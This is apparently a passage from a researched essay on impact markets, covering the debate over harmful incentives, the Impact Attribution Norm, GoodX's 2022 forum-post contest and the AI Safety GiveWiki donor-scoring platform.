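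That restores the investor's motive but leaves the issuer with very little. A higher percentage would pay issuers more but drive investors away. Issuers would no longer have to decide when to sell, but Carey's complaint that a ratcheted price can't fall on bad news still applied. The group built a prototype of this auction on an Ethereum test network, then moved to an ordinary website, partly for safety.

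### What a retro funder saves

*Toward Impact Markets* supports its case for efficiency with an example about conferences. A funder who gives grants in advance spends a day assessing each proposed conference and is right about one in five. A retro funder looks only at conferences that have already happened and saves five days of assessment for every success. The retro funder can therefore pay five times the cost of a conference and still be better off.

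At $10,000 per conference, five grants cost $50,000 and produce one success. If the funder instead buys that success afterwards for the same $50,000, it saves the five days of staff time. If a day of staff time costs $500, the funder could pay up to $52,500.

The essay then goes further and argues that if assessing teams takes up half of the funder's evaluation time, the funder can pay ten times the cost. This multiplies a saving in money by a saving in time, when the two should be added. Ten times the cost would be right only if a day of the funder's time cost as much as a conference. The published version mentions making some funders ten or a hundred times as efficient, but this example doesn't support that.

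Investors who choose as well as the funder did at best break even at $50,000, because they pay for five conferences and sell one. They would want more than that, since they wait a year or so and might lose everything. An investor who could earn 30% elsewhere would need $65,000, which is more than the funder would have spent on grants and staff time together. As in Alexander's malaria calculation, both sides gain only if investors choose better than the funder or run projects more cheaply.

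Drescher answered that they would, because of whom they know. Effective altruism has only about half a dozen large funders, and most people with a good idea have never met any of them. Far more people have a friend or former colleague with some money to invest. A funder might give a stranger's project a 10% chance of success, while a friend knows enough to put it at 20%.

Drescher expressed the condition for a worthwhile investment as a product of two ratios:

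(investor's probability of success ÷ funder's probability) × (funder's cost ÷ investor's cost) > 1 + the return the investor could get elsewhere

If costs are equal and the investor puts the chance of success at 20% and the funder at 10%, the left side is 2, so the investment can beat any alternative that returns less than 100% over the same period. If the investor puts an established charity's chance of success at 99.5% and the funder at 99%, the left side is about 1.005, so the investment can beat only alternatives that return less than about 0.5%. Drescher therefore thought the market was unsuitable for proven programmes such as distributing bed nets, and best for newcomers without a track record.

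The condition assumes that the retro funder passes on everything it saves and that the investor receives all of it. Drescher gave a more realistic example in a reply to Alexander's article in Astral Codex Ten. A funder who would have spent $1 million on 100 grants of $10,000, ten of them successful, instead pays $80,000 for each success and saves $200,000. The founder and the investor might split each payment equally. But an investor whose projects succeed 20% of the time spends $50,000 per success and would receive only $40,000. The investor would profit only if more than one in four projects succeeded, so friends would have to be better judges than Drescher had supposed. That is possible, but people also tend to overrate their friends' projects, and the argument includes no evidence either way.

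For markets without a good retro funder, the group designed a shared pot. Supporters would pay into it and name the certificate they were betting on. An expert jury would later use part of the money to buy shares in successful projects, providing the judgment that Gwern had found missing from speculative markets. But supporters as a group can't take out more than they put in, and Drescher expected that they would rarely profit unless money also came from outside.

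### Gains without losses

Alexander's risky malaria treatment was an example of what Drescher had already called the "distribution mismatch", in which investors share in a project's gains but not in its harms. Cotton-Barratt and a forum member who goes by Ofer made this mismatch their main objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They wrote that Ryan Carey was probably the first to point it out.

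Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and a 50% chance of doing $300,000 worth of harm. Its expected value is half of $100,000 minus half of $300,000, or –$100,000, so a careful grantmaker would refuse it. But if a retro funder pays $100,000 for successes, an investor can expect to receive $50,000 on average, a profit of $40,000 after the project's cost. The project would attract money even if everyone involved agreed that it was a bad idea.

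Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on AI, on dangerous viruses and on building the effective altruism movement, where a well-meant project can do great harm. For example, a paper might speed up the development of dangerous AI, or an outreach campaign might put people off the movement permanently. Drescher had noticed that if the harm is human extinction, any money the investor loses is money they couldn't have spent anyway.

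The group's main defence was the Impact Attribution Norm, which they first called attributed impact. Under it, a project's value is the lower of its ex ante and ex post values. The invented project has an ex ante value of –$100,000. If it succeeds, its ex post value is $100,000, but the lower figure is still –$100,000, so the retro funder pays nothing. The investor is now certain to lose $10,000 and does not invest. Under Christiano's rule for the charity lottery ticket, which depended only on the result, the funder would have paid in full.

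The norm also requires considering the interests of everyone affected, including animals and future generations, so a charity that protects predators can't ignore their prey. Projects must be compared with the ordinary course of events. Otherwise, somebody who regularly attacked computer networks could stop for a month and sell the impact of not attacking. Issuers have to argue in the certificate that their plan looked good by these standards before they began.

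Taken literally, though, the rule of using the lower of the two figures also penalises worthwhile long shots. Suppose a $50,000 project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and otherwise does nothing. Its ex ante value is $100,000, so it is worth funding. Under the norm, it counts as worth $100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so an investor who puts in $50,000 can expect at most $10,000 back. Drescher most wanted investors to find projects like this. A retro funder could instead use the ex ante value only as a test, and pay for results once a project has passed. That would stop penalising long shots, but among projects that barely pass, investors would again prefer those with the widest range of outcomes.

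### Why the norm might fail

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that retro funders would follow the norm, because "buy impact that you like" is simpler and people building a market have an incentive to make things easy for new buyers. One careless buyer can be enough to undermine the norm, since a certificate's price depends on the most that anybody might pay for it. In the invented example, the investor breaks even if there is a one in five chance that someone will pay $100,000 for a success, however many careful funders refuse. In the comments on the post, Ofer applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Even if everyone had thought founding it was a mistake, a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for its certificates could have made them worth $100 million.

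Even a conscientious funder may judge badly in hindsight. After seeing the hypothetical project succeed, the funder may decide that success had always been 90% likely, which would make its ex ante value $60,000, and pay that amount in good faith. The investor, who knew that the odds were even, expects a profit of $20,000. Drescher and colleagues took up Phil Trammell's suggestion that issuers open a prediction market before they start, so that funders can later look up what people expected at the time. This would help funders who misjudge the odds in good faith, but not those who buy carelessly.

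The group had never meant to rely on the norm alone, and *Toward Impact Markets* also planned for curation. Experts would review certificates, issuers and investors might need an invitation, and a market could be limited to one subject. People who exposed a harmful project could sell certificates for doing so. Drescher also hoped that short sellers, who profit when a price falls, would lower the price of certificates in risky projects. Ofer pointed out that this wouldn't work. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million to a buyer, its certificates are worth $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price should expect to lose.

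A commenter called Harsimony suggested that participants put down a deposit, which the retro funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the invented example, the investor would lose the deposit half the time, so a deposit above $80,000 would remove the expected profit. But someone must first work out the size of the deposit, which means predicting harms before the project starts. Other commenters preferred compulsory insurance, which would leave the prediction to insurers. Drescher liked this idea, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe as large as the critics feared.

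### The reply and the critics' response

Drescher, Christie and Brooks answered as the Impact Markets team. They wrote that they had spent June 2021 to March 2022 almost entirely on the risks, and that giving up now would be like abandoning self-driving cars because someone can tamper with street signs. They argued that prize contests already reward results without routinely causing disasters, and that anyone with money and a Twitter following can offer to pay for a reckless project. The team also doubted that many investors would risk a lot of money on a buyer who might never appear.

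They emphasised that their own market was small and controllable. It ran on a single server they could switch off, they could hide or delete any certificate, and at the time it handled only a contest for forum posts. Drescher compared the plan to a bazaar with enough security that thieves prefer to sell their goods elsewhere.

Ofer replied that the comparison assumed the thieves already had somewhere to go. He argued that there was no large source of retroactive funding for work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, so a successful market would create the temptation. He added that other people's ability to cause harm through Twitter was no reason to think launching a market was a good idea.

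Another commenter, Austin, asked why anyone should hold impact markets to a higher standard than start-ups, whose investors also can't lose more than they put in. Cotton-Barratt answered that a start-up usually grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and that people it harms can sue. He was more worried about single acts with lasting effects. At the time, the most sensitive fields mostly attracted people trying to do good, and he feared a market would draw in people trying to do "high-variance things".

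The team's reply mostly describes the small market it had, and it was right about that market. A few people reviewing forum posts could probably catch a dangerous one, and little money was at stake. But the critics' objection applies to the much larger market that the team's case for impact markets depended on, in which investors around the world would back projects that no central funder had time to examine. A small committee could not review all of those projects closely without doing the work that the market was supposed to save.

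Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also saw a conflict of interest. People who build an impact market might hope to sell the impact of having built it, and would lose nothing if it did harm. Drescher had already been giving away shares in the impact of the essay. The critics asked that funders pay for such work only in advance, and that nobody launch a market without at least a weak consensus in the movement. The team promised never to enter its own work in a contest it judged, and said it was open to staying out of other contests too. It pointed out that it had launched before anyone proposed the consensus rule, and asked how to measure consensus. It offered both critics places on a curation committee. It also said it would finish the current contest but not hold another in July.

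## What GoodX tried: a 2022 essay contest and an AI safety donor platform

The Impact Markets team first tested Drescher's design in practice with the contest it had promised its critics it would finish. Drescher, Dony Christie and Matt Brooks ran the contest in 2022 while setting up GoodX, a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. Such a company can have shareholders and make a profit but commits to a public purpose, in this case increasing "contributions to public and common goods" through new market mechanisms. In the contest announcement, Drescher and Brooks wrote that the team was receiving an investment recommended through the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

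### Buying a fifth of a forum post

The team had about $10,000 to spend on posts from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Authors could submit articles that already existed in May and write new ones in June. The team left out seed investment for legal reasons and warned authors not to take money in advance or promise anyone a profit. Without seed investors, the contest worked much like the 2015 Impact Purchase, with a few buyers pricing shares of finished work.

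To compare the posts, the evaluators planned to use the Utility Function Extractor, a tool in which users estimate how many times more valuable one item is than another. Drescher already had rough numbers in mind. She had valued one post at ten times a third post and another at a hundred times that same post, so when she had to compare the first two, she divided one figure by the other. She stopped using the tool and typed her numbers into a spreadsheet instead. The team averaged the evaluators' figures.

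That gave relative values but no prices. As Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* explains, the team estimated how much money and time it would take to find someone and pay them to write an equally good post. It used the early budgets and output of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as a guide. Christiano and Grace had asked sellers to name a price, but GoodX started from what a replacement would cost the buyer, which keeps the buyer from paying more than they would for an ordinary commission.

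The team then offered to buy 20% of each chosen post, the share that roughly used up the budget. A total of $10,000 for these shares implies a value of about $50,000 for all the chosen posts, or an average of about $5,600 for each of the nine posts on the list of winners. A fifth of a post would then average about $1,100. Most authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. This surprised Drescher, because the few authors she had approached before the contest were reluctant to sell at prices like these, given their high hopes for their work. GoodX and Austin Chen of Manifold Markets each took half of the shares.

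*The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* is the only winning title that mentions AI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and ML for machine learning). *Are you really in a race?* draws cautionary tales from Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg, who both worked on nuclear weapons policy. Other winners include posts on preventing newborn deaths, energy in sub-Saharan Africa and factories for plant-based meat.

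The evaluators rejected one article that Drescher thought might do slightly more harm than good. But the announcement mentioned the Impact Attribution Norm only under "Other less important details", and Ofer objected that readers would learn the simpler rule of paying for whatever turns out well. Drescher replied that hardly anyone read the long explanations, and that authors hoping for a few hundred dollars couldn't be expected to read them.

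### Three new articles out of twenty

The team had expected about 40% of the entries to be new, but only three of the 20 valid entries (15%) were. It was fairly sure that the contest had caused those three to be written. The other 17 already existed, so a payment could at most encourage their authors to write more.

Drescher concluded that impact markets need a way to favour work that would not have happened otherwise, and that seed investment was the best candidate. People who can finance a project themselves have no reason to sell shares in it cheaply, so anyone who does sell probably needed the money, and the retro funder's promise to pay later attracted the investor.

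This works only under some conditions. Suppose an author sees a 50% chance that a retro funder will later value her article at $5,000. Half of the certificate is then worth $1,250 to her on average. An investor offers her $500 for that half. If she could write the article anyway, she refuses, because she would lose $750 on average by selling. If she needs the $500 to take a week off work, she accepts, which gives the retro funder evidence that she needed the money.

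But if she privately thinks the chance is 10%, half of the certificate is worth only $250 to her, and she will take the $500 whether or not she needs it. Selling also stops being a sign of need if several investors compete for the shares and bid the price up to $1,250, because she then loses nothing by selling. So a sale is good evidence of need only while investors are scarce, and a successful impact market would attract more investors.

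The contest is weak evidence for seed investment, because its rules invited existing articles. Accepting only posts written after the announcement would have excluded those 17 at no cost, although authors might have written some of the new ones anyway. Many forum posts take a few free evenings and no money, so their authors wouldn't need an investor. Drescher also argues, more convincingly, that seed money lets people try ideas they couldn't otherwise afford to test. Manifund's investors provided such money for forecasting projects the following year.

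### Why GoodX put certificates aside

After the contest, the team spent several months looking for professional funders to work with, including at conferences, and found two, one of whom was Scott Alexander. According to *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* (Drescher, 2023), both soon lost most of their funding because it was tied to the Future Fund, and FTX had collapsed in November 2022.

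The lack of funders made it harder to find issuers. To issue a certificate, founders had to set out their plans, agree on who the contributors were and promise never to issue an overlapping one. Few would do this without a good prospect of being paid. Complying with the law was no easier than it had looked in 2021. Drescher estimated that working out how to serve even accredited investors in the United States could cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and still fail. GoodX therefore kept the existing certificates on its website as an archive and stopped developing the market for them.

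In 2023 GoodX turned to AI safety and to what Drescher (2023), in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape*, calls the long-tail problem. Many AI safety projects consist of one researcher or a very small team. A large funder would have to examine many of them to find a good one, and could then make only a small grant, so it does better to ignore them all and support established organisations. In a talk that year, Drescher noted that total giving by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, tailed off for grants under $1 million, and that it also made fewer grants under $50,000. Meanwhile, some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000.

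Individual donors could fill this gap if they knew about the right projects. Some people earn a lot but can spend only a few hours a year choosing charities. Others work in the field, or share a flat with a researcher, and learn which projects are promising without trying. Drescher wanted the first group to be able to follow the second. AI safety was a convenient place to start because she could recruit evaluators from people she knew. She also knew people in animal rights, but Animal Charity Evaluators already recommended charities there.

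### Credits modelled on carbon credits

GoodX still hoped to bring in profit-seeking investors eventually, and planned to do so in three phases. In the first, evaluators would rate finished projects, and donors would earn a score for having supported the good ones. In the second, once the platform had more than 100 active users a month, GoodX would add a play currency of "impact credits". The donors with the best records could hand out these credits, sharing the evaluators' work. In the third, if the law allowed, people could sell the credits for dollars. Governments and foundations might place standing orders to buy them, and investors would finance projects in the hope of earning credits to sell.

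Drescher took the model from carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions. A certificate covers one project, and Drescher expected even the most successful projects on the platform to be worth at most $1–10 million, too little for active trading. Credits from different projects would be interchangeable, so they could all be traded in one large market. Drescher also noted that sellers of carbon credits don't have to register every project with the US securities regulator.

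But good deeds have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide that carbon credits usually use. Drescher wanted credits to measure a project's total effect. When a reader asked what that meant, she gave the example of a forest that someone protects from logging. The trees absorb carbon dioxide, but loggers may cut down another forest instead and have to travel further to work. More wild animals are also born, and many of them die of hunger or disease. An impact credit would have to combine all these effects into a single number. That number would depend on the evaluators' values, whereas a buyer of carbon credits only has to trust a measurement.

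### How the platform scored donors

GoodX built the first phase. It called the platform AI Safety Impact Markets and in autumn 2023 renamed it AI Safety GiveWiki. Donors registered their past gifts, and a charity could veto an entry that was wrong. The platform then gave each donor a share of the credit for each project. Donors earned a larger share by giving more or by giving earlier, with earliness depending on the order of the donations and not on the dates. Once evaluators had rated a project, the platform calculated:

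donor score = sum over all projects of (donor's share of the credit × evaluators' score for the project)

GoodX illustrated this with two imaginary projects. Evaluators score Antiviral Algae at 200 and Rainwater Refinement at 100. The names and ratings in the table are GoodX's, but the shares are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Donor | Project | Donation | Share of credit | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
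| Ash | Antiviral Algae | last but largest | 45% | 90 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | first | 35% | 70 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | second | 20% | 40 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | early | 40% | 40 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | large | 40% | 40 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | in between | 20% | 20 |

Ryan gave early, as Alex did, but scores lower because the project did less well. If Avery had also made Ryan's donation, Avery's total would be 80, higher than Alex's.

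The platform used these scores to recommend projects that were still raising money. Drescher explained to a reader that it weighted donors by rank rather than by score. Among 92 ranked donors, for example, the first would count for 92 and the second for 91, even if the first had ten times the second's score. Drescher chose this rule because she thought wealth was much more unevenly distributed than expertise. The platform also ignored any donor who supplied more than 90% of a project's support, so that no single person could decide the project's ranking.

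### The 2023 recommendations

For its third round of evaluations, GoodX recruited ten outside evaluators, including Linda Linsefors, who had argued for reviving the Impact Purchase, but some did not have time to take part. The evaluators were supposed to rate individual papers, videos and events, but there were far too many, and only two received more than two ratings, according to *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023). Drescher discarded these scores and used a simpler exercise in which each evaluator divided 1,000 credits among whole projects.

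The instructions kept much of the Impact Attribution Norm. Evaluators were to consider what impact people could have expected from a project beforehand, so that a bad project couldn't score well by luck, and whether someone else would have done the same work anyway. They were to ignore the project's cost. Drescher argued that donors to an expensive project were already at a disadvantage, since their money could have earned them more credit elsewhere. That is true for each dollar, but the ranking used total scores, so a donor with enough money could outrank a better judge with less.

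FAR AI, a research organisation, came first with 1,768 credits, followed by AI Safety Events with 1,457. The EA Hotel came third. In Linsefors's experience, funders could never make up their minds about it. One evaluator thought its direct results were unimpressive and its indirect ones were "really good" but hard to measure, so the evaluators were partly guessing even after the work was done. Forum member calebp wrote that he was "very confused" about what to conclude from the ranking, and asked whether FAR AI and AI Safety Events had really had a similar impact. Drescher said yes, except that the events had taken place in 2022.

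Donors saw a different list, because the recommendations depended on who had supported each project. AI Safety Events was missing from the top because it lacked donation records. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* lists FAR AI first, then the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international policy, and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. Their support scores were 213, 213 and 212. Because 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, their order meant little.

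The platform had data on 220 donors, but only 36 had supplied their own records. GoodX had taken most of the rest from public lists of grants. The top three donors in the full ranking, which GoodX kept private, were Jaan Tallinn (a wealthy supporter of AI safety research), Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund. GoodX acknowledged that its top three recommendations mostly showed which projects were popular with the movement's professional grantmakers. The platform was supposed to find projects that such funders had missed, but for lack of other data it largely repeated their choices. It also offered some alternatives, such as Pour Demain and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which scored 209 with little or no help from professional grantmakers.

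### Stated budgets and likely donations

GoodX attracted scouts, the well-informed donors whose choices others would follow, by telling them how much money they might influence. In May 2023, *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023) reported expressions of interest from donors with about $200,000 to give. Greg Colbourn firmly committed another $50,000 to projects seeking a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. By September, 38 donors had registered budgets totalling $391,000. The total rose later that autumn to $614,401 from about 50 donors, and by November it was over $700,000.

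Apart from Colbourn's commitment, these were donors' approximate annual budgets, and nobody had to spend them through the platform. When the total was $614,401, GoodX had data from over 200 donors but only 14 active scouts. It told potential scouts that their records might redirect some of the money, probably less than 10%, or about $61,000. Drescher had made a similar estimate when the total was $391,000. If about 50 projects shared 10% of that, the average project would get less than $1,000. She understood why founders spent no more than five minutes posting an existing proposal, and in some cases she posted it for them.

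The score preserved two features of the certificates, judgment in hindsight and credit for early support. Drescher compared it to the value of certificate shares that their owner can no longer sell. Donors who chose well on GiveWiki gained more influence over other people's giving, much as successful investors gain more money to invest. But the donors had nothing to resell and could not get their money back, which was the problem Drescher had set out to solve in 2021. The only financial reward GoodX envisaged for the time being was a prize for the highest-ranked donors, if a funder offered one. Because donors could not profit, the platform avoided securities law and gave investors no reason to gamble on harmful projects, but it also gave people outside the movement little reason to take part.

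### After 2023

The third round is the last that GoodX is known to have completed. Its recommendations for the 2023 giving season are the platform's last dated results. In March 2024, Drescher answered a reader's question about how she defined impact. An undated copy of the platform's home page, GiveWiki's *Your Crowdsourced Charity Evaluator*, gives the company's name as Good Exchange and still lists the play currency as a future feature.

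Drescher moved on to other work. In one version of her forum profile, she described an AI product for mental health in development. By June 2026, she was looking for grantmaking roles in AI safety and related fields. GoodX does not appear to have announced a closure, so it is unclear whether the company still exists. Others have kept working on the idea. *What happened to impact markets*, a later forum post, sets out a plan to demonstrate such markets with "fake dollars" first, in the hope of convincing donors that the valuations are sound.
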